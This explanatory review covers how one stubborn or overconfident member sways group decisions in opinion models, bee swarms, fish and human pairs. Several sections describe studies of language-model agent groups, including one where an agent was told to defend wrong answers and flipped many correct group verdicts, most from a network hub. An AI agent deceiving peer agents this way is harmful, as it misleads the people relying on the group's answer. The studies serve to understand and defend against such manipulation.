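In a group of ten, a zealot for an option that is 20 per cent worse takes only about twice as long to win over the whole group as a zealot for an equally good option. In a group of 100, the same zealot would need about a billion updates per member, so the better option is safe in practice. Until then, support for B stays near the low level that the equation predicts, and only an exceptionally long run of luck can bring the whole group to B.

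The table also shows that a small group has no sharp threshold. With nine ordinary members, the dividing line is at r = 0.9, but a zealot for an option of quality 0.8 is not much slower than one for 0.92, because the group is too small for exponential growth to have much effect.

### Rules under which one voice is not enough

Other well-known papers conclude that a stubborn minority needs 10 or 17 per cent of the group. Their results differ from the voter model's mostly because their members update by a different rule.

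In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) divide a large population at random into groups of three. Anyone in a group's minority adopts the majority's opinion, except inflexible members, who never change theirs. Everyone then reshuffles into new groups of three. With no inflexible members, whichever opinion starts above 50 per cent wins.

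Inflexible supporters of A lower the starting share A needs to win. If they make up 10 per cent of the population, A needs about 43.5 per cent, including them. If it starts lower, it ends up with about 11.5 per cent, little more than the inflexible members alone. Once they exceed 3 − 2√2 of the population, or about 17 per cent, A wins from any starting share. With 20 per cent inflexible and no other supporters at first, A still needs 15 rounds to reach a majority and 21 to convert practically everyone.

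The threshold exists because an ordinary member of a group of three changes sides only if both of the others disagree with it, and a lone zealot can be only one of those two. When A's supporters are a small share p, the chance of meeting one of them is p, but the chance of meeting two is only p². Kitching and colleagues study a more general rule in which a member switches at a rate proportional to the opposing share raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the voter model, and a power of 2 gives the same 17 per cent threshold that Galam and Jacobs found.

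When the power is below 1, small minorities have more influence than their numbers suggest. This can work against zealots, because the remaining dissenters become the small minority as the zealots approach complete success. Kitching and colleagues find that this can prevent full agreement in an infinite population even when there are many zealots. They add that experiments with human participants have found this kind of minority influence.

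The figure of about 10 per cent comes from a rule that lets members hold both opinions for a time. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) start with a committed minority supporting A and everyone else supporting B. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of the opinions it holds to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other. If not, the listener adds it to its own.

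A supporter of B who hears A still believes B, and drops it only if they hear A again before they hear B. If they hear B first, they go back to believing only B. When few members are committed to A, most listeners hear B next. Xie and colleagues calculate that in a very large, fully mixed population, the outcome changes abruptly when the committed share reaches 9.789 per cent. Just below this share, about 65 per cent of the population still holds only B, and just above it, everyone ends up with A.

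Xie and colleagues point out that a fully mixed group of any finite size always adopts the committed opinion eventually, however small the committed share. The time to agreement grows with the logarithm of the group's size if that share is above the threshold of about 10 per cent, and exponentially if it is below. A single committed member is just above the threshold in a group of ten and far below it in a group of 100, although a threshold for very large populations is only a rough guide at the smaller size.

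The 10 per cent threshold also does not apply to every rule of this kind. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold ranges from 10 to 40 per cent if some members are more committed than others. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) finds in a different model that the required share can be a small minority or almost half of the population, depending on the parameters. A designer therefore has to work out how many stubborn members a group can tolerate under the rule it uses.

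### Zealots on both sides

A lone zealot's eventual victory also requires that no equally stubborn member oppose it. If each option has at least one zealot, the group can never settle permanently on either, because someone always keeps advertising the other. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner saw this as a possible explanation for why large electorates never become unanimous, however often they vote.

Under the plain voter model, average support for each option matches the balance of zealots, the members who never change their choice. Two zealots for A and one for B give A two-thirds of the ordinary members on average, whether there are 30 of them or 30,000. But with few zealots, support can swing far from the average. With one on each side, every division of the group is about equally likely at any given moment, so A has at least 90 per cent support about a tenth of the time. With eight on each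 side, A's support typically stays within about 12 percentage points of an even split. In a large group, the size of these swings depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on their share of the group, so a few can prevent a lasting majority among many voters.

A second zealot, committed to the better option, can therefore undo much of the first one's effect. In Zakir and colleagues' equation, one zealot for B takes over a group of ten when the qualities of A and B are 1 and 0.92. If another of the ten is a zealot for A, support for A settles at about 58 per cent among the remaining eight. That majority may be too small for a group that needs nearly everyone to agree before it acts.

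Opposing zealots have a different effect under Galam and Jacobs' majority rule. If both sides have the same number of zealots, and each side's zealots make up no more than 25 per cent of the population, the initial majority still wins, although it cannot convert the other side's zealots. Above 25 per cent each, the population always ends in an even split. A small advantage in zealots matters more than it does in the voter model. If one side has 15 per cent and the other 17, the side with more zealots can win from a starting share of about 47 per cent. If its lead in zealots grows to about five and a half percentage points, it wins from any starting share.

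## One stubborn member in a group that averages opinions

When members copy one another, supporters of the better option advertise for longer, which limits a lone zealot's influence. Repeated averaging has no such safeguard. Each member's evidence enters only once, in a first estimate, and every round of averaging dilutes it, while a member who never updates keeps the same opinion throughout.

### Averaging with a weight matrix

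The standard model of repeated averaging is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), the social psychologist French had earlier proposed a simpler version to measure each member's power over the group's final opinion.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai are rating option A out of 10. Ben hears both of the others, while Ana and Cai hear only Ben. In each round, everyone replaces their rating with the plain average of their own rating and those they hear. The weights form a matrix W, with one row for each listener:

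| | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Cai's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cai | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If x(k) is the list of ratings after k rounds, then x(k + 1) = Wx(k). With this matrix, which the tutorial also uses, all three ratings converge on the same value. Ben's first rating has a weight of 3/7 in that value, and Ana's and Cai's have 2/7 each. Ben counts for more because both of the others hear him.

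Now suppose A deserves a 4 and the panel has already settled on a 7 for its rival, B. Ana and Ben start at 4, but Cai gives A a 10. If Cai then revises by the same rule as everyone else, all three end up at 5.7 and the panel chooses B. In Ben's seat, Cai would have raised the final rating to 6.6, still below B's 7. Because the scale stops at 10, exaggeration alone cannot tip this decision.

### A member who never updates

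If Cai refuses to revise, the last row of the matrix becomes 0, 0, 1. The ratings then develop as follows:

| Rounds | Ana | Ben | Cai | Panel's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 |

B would still win if the panel stopped after one round and took the mean, but a second round of discussion lets Cai tip the decision to A.

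No member's rating can settle below 10. Suppose one did, and consider the member with the lowest rating. That rating must equal the average of the ratings this member hears. None of those is lower, so they must all be equally low. The same is true of the ratings those members hear, and so on until we reach Cai, whose rating would also have to be below 10. But Cai's rating is 10, so this is impossible. The argument works for any number of members and any weights, provided that everyone hears Cai directly or through others and nobody else is stubborn. With a second stubborn member, the others generally end up between the two.

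The group's size and weights do affect how long this takes. From the second round on, the gap between Ana's rating and Cai's shrinks by a sixth per round, so it halves about every four rounds. If Ben gave Cai's rating a weight of 1 per cent and split the rest between himself and Ana, halving the gap would take about 138 rounds. In a group where everyone gives everyone equal weight, halving the gap takes about seven rounds with ten members and 69 with a hundred. A lone zealot takes just as long to win over half of a group of the same size when members copy one another and the options are equally good, because copying a random colleague moves a member, on average, exactly as far as averaging does.

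### Keeping some attachment to the first opinion

In the 1990s, Friedkin and Johnsen changed the model so that members never entirely abandon their starting point. In its simplest form, each member gives a weight of γ to their own first opinion in every round, and the remaining 1 − γ to the usual average:

x(k + 1) = (1 − γ)Wx(k) + γx(0)

Only the stubborn member has γ = 1. Everyone's evidence now counts again in each round, so the stubborn member can pull the others only part of the way. With γ = 0.2, Ana settles at 5.9 and Ben at 6.9. Cai's 10 still brings the panel's mean to 7.6, so A still wins. Ana and Ben would need a γ above one third to keep the mean below 7.

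Group size now affects both where opinions settle and how quickly. The table shows how much weight a stubborn member's opinion has in the others' final opinions when, apart from this attachment, everyone gives everyone equal weight.

| Attachment to first opinion (γ) | Group of 10 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 4% |

Members' attachment to their initial opinions, even if slight, protects a large group, but it does much less for a committee of ten. It also generally prevents members who start with different opinions from ever agreeing completely. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, add that an honest but less competent member who is especially stubborn will pull the group away from better opinions.

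### Members who seldom listen

Few people ignore others' opinions completely. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies "forceful" agents, who influence some of the people they meet without changing their own opinion, but occasionally take in someone else's. Members meet in pairs. Two ordinary members both adopt the average of their opinions, while a member who meets a forceful agent may move at least halfway towards the agent's opinion, and the agent's opinion stays the same.

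Because even forceful agents listen sometimes, everyone still reaches agreement. The value they agree on depends partly on who happens to meet whom and in what order, but it no longer has to be the forceful agent's own. Suppose everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, listeners always move halfway towards the other member's opinion, and the forceful agent changes its opinion in only one of every ten meetings in which it changes someone else's. Its initial opinion then counts, on average, as much as those of ten ordinary members combined. That is 53 per cent of the total weight in a group of ten and 9 per cent in a group of 100.

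Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this dilution. As a well-connected network grows, the excess influence of a fixed number of forceful agents disappears, provided each agent's total influence on others stays constant. The proof does not cover a broadcaster whose audience grows with the network. The dilution is also weaker in a network of tight clusters with few links between them, because a forceful agent there mostly hears opinions it has already shaped.

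### Position in the network

A stubborn member does more damage from the middle of the line than from the end. Cai needs 20 rounds to bring Ana to 9.8 from the end, but would bring both of the others to 9.8 in five rounds from Ben's seat in the middle, because nobody in between would dilute Cai's opinion. When the others keep some attachment to their first opinions, position also affects their final opinions. With γ = 0.2, Cai would hold both colleagues at 8 from the middle seat, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 from the end.

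Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with six agents in two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If one agent is forceful towards a neighbour in its own cluster, its weight in the final opinion rises from the usual 17 per cent to about 20, and the neighbour's weight falls by the same amount. If it is instead forceful towards the agent across the link, the weight of each member of its cluster rises to about 21 per cent, and the weight of each member of the other cluster falls to 12.5. The whole cluster gains because its members' opinions blend before they cross the link.

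Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen model to compare a star, in which the outer members talk only to a central hub, with a complete network, in which everyone talks to everyone. They assume that one member, the attacker, never changes its opinion. If members divide their attention equally, the attacker's share of the group's average opinion falls towards zero as the network grows, both in a complete network and when the attacker is an outer member of a star. An attacker at the hub keeps a large share however many members join, because the outer members listen only to the hub.

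A persuasive attacker may get more than an equal share of attention. Suppose members ultimately give their own first opinions a weight of 20 per cent, and those who hear the attacker alongside others give it a fifth of their attention. Under the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, the attacker's weight in the final opinion of a very large network is then 80 per cent at the hub of a star, 44 per cent in a complete network and 26 per cent at the edge of a star.

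They tested this ranking with groups of six language-model agents. They told the attacker to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer to a multiple-choice question for ten rounds. Of the questions that the other agents would all have answered correctly without an attacker, the attacker turned 65 per cent from right to wrong when it was at the hub of a star, 33 per cent in a complete network and 24 per cent when it was at the edge of a star. These figures are averages over six models and two sets of questions, and the models differed considerably in how easily the attacker swayed them.

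### Do language models average?

It is less clear that language models update as the equations assume. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to their agents' stated probabilities, it accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation. But *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were barely attached to their first opinions. In groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control, the first opinion never had a weight above 0.04. The agents instead drifted towards a view that all copies of the model shared, and accounting for this drift cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

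The two findings may be compatible. Abedini and colleagues let honest agents answer from their own knowledge, so an agent's first opinion was usually the model's own view. Probine and colleagues assigned each agent a stance, which could differ from that view. Mathematically, a constant pull towards any fixed value limits a stubborn member's influence. But if that value is the model's own view, the group is only as accurate as that view, however accurate the members' first opinions were.

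Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, also found that agents converged on an opinion DeGroot's model did not predict. Disagreement among 20 agents shrank at about the predicted rate. But the model's predictions of whether the agents would end up for, neutral or against were right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The agents tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, whatever most of them had believed at first.

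Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models responded to a single peer, and found that some updates fell outside the range of the two opinions, which averaging cannot produce. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the network's overall connectivity had almost no effect on the final opinion. This is compatible with the finding about hubs, since Abedini and colleagues moved a single attacker around a small network. With four of the eight models, the simulated population came to believe false claims confidently, so a group of language models can go badly wrong without a stubborn member. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups that averaged freely, where small distortions in the messages built up into a confidently wrong consensus. Groups anchored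 to their first opinions moved much less.

### Weighting neighbours by confidence

So far, the weights have depended on who hears whom. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, make them depend on reported confidence as well. Each agent judges whether a claim is true (y = 0) or false (y = 1) and reports a confidence p between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, agent i then calculates a score from its own report and those of its neighbours j:

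s = (αp_i y_i + (1 − α)Σp_j y_j) / (αp_i + (1 − α)Σp_j)

The agent calls the claim false if s is at least 0.5, and true otherwise. The self-weight, α, determines how much the agent's own answer counts. At α = 0.5 it counts the same as an equally confident neighbour's, and at α = 0.25 it counts a third as much.

Suppose seven agents stand in a ring, each hearing the two beside it, and the claim is true. Six honest agents answer "true" at 0.6, while a liar answers "false" at 1.0 and never changes. At α = 0.25, an agent next to the liar has 0.15 behind "true" from itself and 0.45 from its other neighbour, against 0.75 behind "false" from the liar. It flips to "false" with a score of 0.56, and the liar's other neighbour does the same. The next agent on each side has 0.45 behind "false" from the neighbour that flipped, against 0.60 behind "true", so it keeps its answer. The spread stops there,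 leaving a four-to-three majority for "true".

At α = 0.5 nobody flips, because the liar's 0.5 is less than the opposing 0.6. The liar converts its neighbours only if α is 0.4 or lower. In a complete network nobody flips even at α = 0.25, because each honest agent hears from five others and the liar's 0.75 is less than the opposing 2.4.

The ring is safe only if the converts keep reporting 0.6. If being outweighed made them more confident, and each reported more than 0.8, the false answer would spread around the whole ring. The liar also gains much more influence if some honest agents are already wrong. The table shows how many of the seven end up with the right answer when everyone's confidence stays fixed. In the last column, two adjacent honest agents start out wrong, and the nearer one is two places from the liar.

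| Network and self-weight | Honest agents all start right | Two honest agents start wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, α = 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Ring, α = 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Complete, α = 0.25 | 6 | 0 |
| Complete, α = 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

If the liar had honestly answered "true" with confidence 0.6, most agents would have ended up right in every case, so the liar tips three of the four decisions in the last column. The complete network at α = 0.25 fails even though "true" starts with more total confidence than "false", 2.4 against 2.2. Each agent discounts its own answer, so the four who are right see more support for "false" and switch. The two who were wrong switch to "true", but return to "false" in the next round.

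### The experiment with fact-checked claims

Han and colleagues tested the rule only on honest agents. They collected 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined between January and June 2025, 252 of them false. Groups of seven agents judged each claim ten times, in networks ranging from a star, where the hub decided after one round, to a complete network, where discussion could last up to ten rounds. All the agents in a group normally ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3.

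In a complete network, GPT-4o agents were right 85 per cent of the time with α = 0.75, compared with 76 per cent when they read one another's messages without a formula. In a star, the figures were 82 and 71 per cent. The other two models also improved, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Reported confidence alone does not explain the gain. With α = 0, agents used their neighbours' confidence but ignored their own answers, and GPT-4o scored 74 per cent in the complete network and 69 per cent in the star, slightly worse than without a formula.

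In a separate test of centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended on which model was the hub. When a GPT-4o hub received reports from a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, the group was right 82 per cent of the time. With a GPT-3.5 hub, it was right 77 per cent of the time, even though one branch of the network ran on GPT-4o. The hub's answer was the group's answer, so the better agents could not correct it afterwards. A lying hub could therefore decide the group's answer without persuading any other member.

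Denser networks were more accurate on average and reached agreement sooner, but they also produced more high-confidence mistakes. In one complete network, seven agents considered the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly called it false, with confidence between 0.59 and 0.63, and three called it true, at 0.55 to 0.58. After three rounds all seven called it true, with confidence of up to 0.80. The starting confidences don't explain this, because under the formula none of the four would have switched in the first round at any value of α. The agents also read one another's reasons, including a plausible story that spiders run for the nearest cover, which might be a person.

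## What limits a persistent or overconfident individual in bees, fish and people

The agents that judged the claim about spiders could use only their own knowledge and one another's messages, whereas a scout bee can fly to a site and inspect it herself. This and several other habits limit how far one scout can push a swarm towards a poor site.

### A scout who dances too long

After each trip to her site, a scout cuts about 15 circuits from her dance. The American Scientist article compares two bees. One starts with 90 circuits for an excellent site and performs 315 in total (90 + 75 + 60 and so on). The other starts with 30 for a mediocre site and performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference overall.

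Fading therefore magnifies mistakes as well as sound judgements. If the second bee wrongly started at 90, the mediocre site would get seven times the advertising it deserves. But she would stop after six dances, having advertised it only as much as one honest supporter advertises an excellent site. A bee whose dances never got shorter would pass that total on her fourth trip and carry on. A scout who has finished dancing for a site gives up dancing altogether about 80 per cent of the time.

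Seeley, Visscher and Passino also built a computer model in which they could change how quickly dances fade. When dances faded more slowly than in nature, swarms often reached a quorum at several sites at once. When dances faded faster, swarms struggled to reach one anywhere. They changed the fading rate for every bee at once, so the results don't show what a single tireless dancer would do.

Recruits limit her influence further by inspecting the site before they dance for it. Suppose, for illustration, that every 90 circuits bring in one recruit who dances. A scout who reports the mediocre site accurately performs 45 circuits and gains half a recruit on average. Each recruit gains half a recruit in turn, and the site ends up with two supporters. If the first scout performs 315 circuits by mistake, she gains three or four recruits, but they inspect the site and perform only 45 circuits each,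 so support stops growing at about eight bees. If they repeated her dance without inspecting the site, the 3.5 recruits would bring in 12 more, and those 12 another 43. The mediocre site would then gain supporters as fast as an excellent one.

This is a natural case of receiver-side evaluation, in which the recipient checks a message's content instead of relying on the sender's confidence. Such checking can't correct for a report that nobody makes. On Appledore Island, Maine, swarms chose the best of five nest boxes in four trials out of five. In the fifth, the two scouts that discovered the best box didn't dance for it and the swarm settled on a worse one, so their silence probably did more harm than one long dance could have.

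### Stop signals and the quorum

Scouts can also interrupt one another. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, describe how a scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another. A bee who receives several such signals goes back to having no favourite. Engineers have built the same mechanism, called cross-inhibition, into robot swarms. Among bees collecting food, according to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, one stop signal seldom ends a dance, but repeated signals together reduce recruitment.

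A bee who dances for a long time presumably gives her opponents more chances to interrupt her. But in the model that Reina and colleagues use, a bee who rates her site highly also sends more stop signals and is slower to abandon the site, so an overconfident scout would silence more rivals as well as recruit more followers. She is limited by the number of bees who support other sites. In the model, a site's supporters receive stop signals at a rate proportional to the sum, over all rival sites, of each site's quality times its share of the swarm. A bee who overrates her site threefold sends about as many signals as three honest bees, while her opponents may number in the dozens.

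Stop signals can make a swarm decide too hastily. Reina and colleagues predict from a model that when signalling is strong compared with individual discovery and abandonment, the first few sites found can gain an unbeatable lead. They say that experiments still need to confirm their predictions. Stop signals are more clearly useful when two sites are equally good. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, explain that a deadlock between equal sites breaks once the rate of signalling passes a critical value, which is lower for better sites. A single bee could influence which of the two sites wins without making the swarm worse off.

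The quorum limits her in a different way, because it depends on how many bees are at a site, not on how much they dance. Swarms on Appledore Island began to prepare for flight when observers could see 15 or more scouts at a nest box at once. Since scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, that meant about 150 bees were visiting the box. A scout adds only herself to the count, however long she dances, so the eight supporters in the illustration would fall far short of a quorum.

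Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested whether the number of scouts at a site matters by putting five identical boxes close together, so that the scouts spread out among them. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off after discovering the boxes, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. In their computer model, a lower quorum gave faster but less accurate decisions. A quorum of 15 to 20 balanced speed and accuracy well, and is close to the number at which real swarms begin to prepare for takeoff.

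### Following a dance without copying the verdict

A bee can rely on others in deciding where to look and still judge the site for herself. List and colleagues gave each kind of reliance its own parameter. In each period of their model, a bee who isn't dancing takes up site j with probability:

p_j = (1 − λ)π_j + λf_j

Here π_j is the chance of finding site j unaided, and f_j is the share of all bees currently dancing for it. The interdependence parameter, λ, runs from 0, where bees ignore one another's dances, to 1, where dances alone determine which sites they visit. μ is the probability that a bee dances without assessing the site. The length of her dance varies randomly around the site's true quality if she assesses it, and around a constant, K, that is the same for every site if she doesn't.

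In the simulation, 200 bees chose between five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Each version ran 250 times. In the first version, every bee assessed her site (μ = 0). A site won if it had more than twice as many dancers as its closest rival and more than 20 per cent of the bees were dancing. The table shows how often the best site won.

| Interdependence (λ) | Accurate bees | Inaccurate bees |
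|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3% |

In nearly all the other runs, no site won. About one in six of the inaccurate bees' dances was at least 2.7 times as long as the site deserved. Yet with λ at 0.8, the second-best site won only five of the 250 runs and the three worst sites won none. Individual errors largely cancelled out because the next bee to visit a site assessed it afresh.

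The results were quite different when bees stopped assessing their sites and danced about as long for any of them as the best one deserved (K = 10). In one run with λ = 0.8 and every bee copying (μ = 1), a little early dancing for the second-worst site made its support suddenly snowball. The same could have happened with any other site. List and colleagues compare this to choosing a restaurant because it is full, when the diners inside chose it for the same reason.

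The best site's advantage shrinks as more dances are copies. If half of all dances are copies, the average dance for the second-best site rises from 90 to 95 per cent of the length of the average dance for the best site, and that for the worst site rises from 30 to 65 per cent. In the simulations, the best site won consistently only when enough bees made their own assessments.

Galla (2010), in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, simplified the model so that it could be solved with equations. Galla gave each dancer a constant chance of stopping in every period, lower for better sites, instead of fixing the length of a dance at the start. In an infinitely large swarm where all sites are equally easy to find, the best site has the most dancers as long as bees do some assessing. Its lead is greatest when both assessment and interdependence are high,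 which supports the conclusion of List and colleagues.

In a finite swarm, chance can put a worse site ahead. Galla found that this happens mostly when bees rarely assess sites, and more often in smaller swarms. Random swings in a site's share of dancers are 2.5 times as large in a swarm of 400 bees as in one of 2,500.

### One dancer who never stops

Neither version of the model includes a bee who behaves differently from the rest, but Galla's equations can easily be extended to include one. Suppose one bee, a zealot, dances for the second-best site in every period, while all the others follow the usual rules, with λ at 0.8 and the five sites that List and colleagues used. The table gives the average number of bees, including the zealot, who would eventually be dancing for each of the top two sites. These figures come from the extended model and were not reported by Galla.

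| Swarm | Without the zealot: best site / second-best | With the zealot: best site / second-best |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bees, all assess their sites | 147 / 19 | 139 / 28 |
| 20 bees, all assess their sites | 15 / 2 | 7 / 9 |
| 200 bees, nine dances in ten are copies | 67 / 51 | 58 / 65 |

A tireless dancer has little effect on a normal swarm, but the same bee would tip a swarm of 20, or one of 200 in which most bees copied. Independent assessment therefore protects a small group less, which is consistent with the zealot calculations for copying groups. The zealot's influence also depends on the quality of her site. If she danced for the worst of the five, only one or two bees would be dancing for it even in the swarm of 20, because recruits who inspected it would soon stop dancing.

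A swarm could also reduce her influence by paying less attention to dances, but it would then benefit less from rare discoveries. March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel (2024), in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems*, studied Galla's version with two sites and with every bee assessing. In one case the better site had a quality of 10 but no bee could find it unaided, while a site of quality 7 was easy to find. The better site could keep its supporters only if λ was above about 0.43. Below that, too few bees followed its dances to replace the supporters it lost.

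March-Pons and colleagues also found that greater interdependence let the swarm tell apart sites that were more alike, though it took longer. In Reina and colleagues' model, by contrast, stronger signalling makes decisions faster but less accurate. March-Pons and colleagues attribute the difference to stop signals, which their own model leaves out. So how much a group should listen to its members depends partly on whether those members can silence one another.

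### Dancers whose recruits come back hungry

A bee might also adjust her dancing when recruits fail to find what she advertised. Oxman, Feinerman and Shafir tested this with food instead of nest sites in *Honey bees increase recruitment effort when dance information is honest* (2026). They let one bee feed at a location and controlled what happened to the others that came. The others found sugar solution in the "honest" treatment and an empty feeder in the "liar" treatment, while in the "unverified" treatment the researchers caught them on arrival. The dancing bee always found food herself, so the "liars" had no reason to think they were misleading anyone.

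The researchers then moved the feeder to a new location and caught every other bee who came to it. Over time, dancers from the honest treatment performed more circuits for the new location, those from the unverified treatment performed fewer, and those from the liar treatment did not change. So the colony didn't punish a dancer whose recruits had found no food, although her dancing would fall behind that of dancers whose recruits had found some. Oxman and colleagues found no sign that followers treated the three kinds of dancer differently, so any correction seems to come from the dancer herself.

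In *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability*, Steigman (2026) quotes Shafir's explanation that a bee recruits for the colony and not for her own interests. The same is true of a scout in a swarm, who shares her nestmates' need for a good home and has little to gain by misleading them. We can therefore learn much more about error than about deceit from research on bees. List and colleagues assume in their model that bees may judge a site differently but all want the same thing from it.

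Some of the bees' protections should still work against a liar. Recruits who inspect a poor site will find that it is poor whatever the dancer's motive, and one liar can't supply 150 visitors. But fading relies on the dancer to restrain herself. A deceitful scout could keep dancing and use stop signals against supporters of the best site. A designer who borrows from bees needs to replace that self-restraint with a limit that members can't ignore.

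### Strong preferences in a shoal of fish

Members of an animal group don't always want the same thing, and some may care about the outcome more than others. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) studied such conflicts in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*. In their main simulation, each animal moves in a direction that combines its neighbours' influence with its own preferred direction. The weight on its own preference determines how stubborn it is. A minority with a strong enough preference could lead the whole group to its target, against the wishes of a larger but less stubborn faction.

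Couzin and colleagues found that adding animals with no preference to the simulated group returned control to the majority, even though such animals will follow anyone. These animals tend to go the way most of their neighbours are going, so they respond more to how many others favour a direction than to how strongly any of them favours it. Once there were enough of them, the majority's numbers outweighed the minority's determination. With too many, however, random movement weakened the influence of both factions, and the majority's advantage shrank again.

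The researchers tested this with golden shiners, a small freshwater fish. They trained some to expect food at a yellow target and others at a blue one. Shiners are naturally attracted to yellow, so the fish trained on yellow had the stronger preference. When five of these swam with six trained on blue, the shoal usually went to the yellow target despite the blue majority. Adding five or ten untrained fish made the shoal choose blue more often.

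This is good evidence that a minority with a stronger preference can outweigh a majority, but not that a single fish can steer a shoal, because the minority was only one fish smaller than the majority. The fish also weren't misreporting, since each swam towards a target where it had learned to expect food. The lesson for a group with one stubborn member is that members without a view can protect the majority if they respond to numbers, but will add to the stubborn member's influence if they respond to whoever pushes hardest, as the recruits in the illustration would if they repeated an exaggerated dance.

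### Two people sharing their confidence

People can tell one another how sure they are, but this helps only if their statements of confidence are comparable. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person answered alone, and when their answers differed, the pair discussed them and agreed on one. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew, and compared it with the pair's.

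In their model of the discussion, each person receives a noisy reading of the difference, x, which is positive if the second display seems to contain the target and negative if the first does. Each person's readings scatter around the true difference, Δ, with standard deviation σ, and their sensitivity is s = 1/σ. Each person then conveys x/σ, the reading divided by their usual noise. The pair adds the two figures and chooses the second display if the total is positive.

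That total has an average of Δ(s₁ + s₂). Each figure contributes a variance of 1, so the standard deviation of the total is √2. Dividing one by the other gives the pair's sensitivity:

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two equally sensitive people do about 41 per cent better together than either does alone. But if the weaker person's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the better person's, the pair does worse than the better person alone. The experiments supported this. Pairs with similar sensitivities gained from talking freely, even without being told whether their answers were right, while pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member.

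This can happen without anyone exaggerating. A person with poor eyesight will sometimes get a reading that stands out from their own noise and sound as sure as a sharp-eyed partner, despite being less likely to be right. The pair would do better to sum x/σ², which gives less weight to the noisier person. The pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than that of the better member. This is the same principle as weighting votes by their log-odds, and it has the same drawback that the pair needs to know how good each member really is.

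In the model, an overconfident weaker person multiplies their figure by k. If their sensitivity is a fraction r of their partner's, the pair's sensitivity becomes (kr + 1)/√(k² + 1) times the better person's. The last column of the table gives the value of k at which the pair does no better than its better member, calculated from this formula rather than measured in the experiments.

| Weaker member's sensitivity (better member = 1) | Pair sharing confidence as in the model | Pair with the best possible weights | Inflation that cancels the gain |
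|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | none is enough |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 4.4 times |
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 | already cancelled |

Overconfidence between equals reduces the benefit of having a partner, but it can't make the pair worse than either member alone. A pair with a large gap in ability can tolerate much less of it. If one member is half as sensitive as the other, that member only has to inflate their confidence by a third for the pair to do no better than its more sensitive member. Halving their stated confidence instead would bring the pair to the best possible sensitivity, 1.12 times that of the more sensitive member.

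### Treating unequal partners as equals

In principle, partners could correct for such differences as they learn how reliable each of them is. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues tested this in *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures* (2015). They had pairs in Denmark, Iran and China do a similar visual task and estimated how much weight each person gave their partner's opinion compared with their own.

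The participants gave the two partners' opinions nearly equal weight, whatever the real difference in ability. The better members listened to their partners too much, and the weaker members listened too little. The bias persisted when the researchers told participants how much their abilities differed, and when they paid them for joint accuracy. It does little harm when partners are similar, but a pair with one much weaker member fails to use much of what the better member knows.

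Meyen and colleagues' groups of three also leaned towards equal weights, and lost little accuracy by doing so. Equal weighting gives a member less to gain by sounding certain. But the people in Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiment had evidence about who was better and still made too little use of it. Group members may therefore fail to notice and discount a weak but confident colleague, even when everyone can see the scores.

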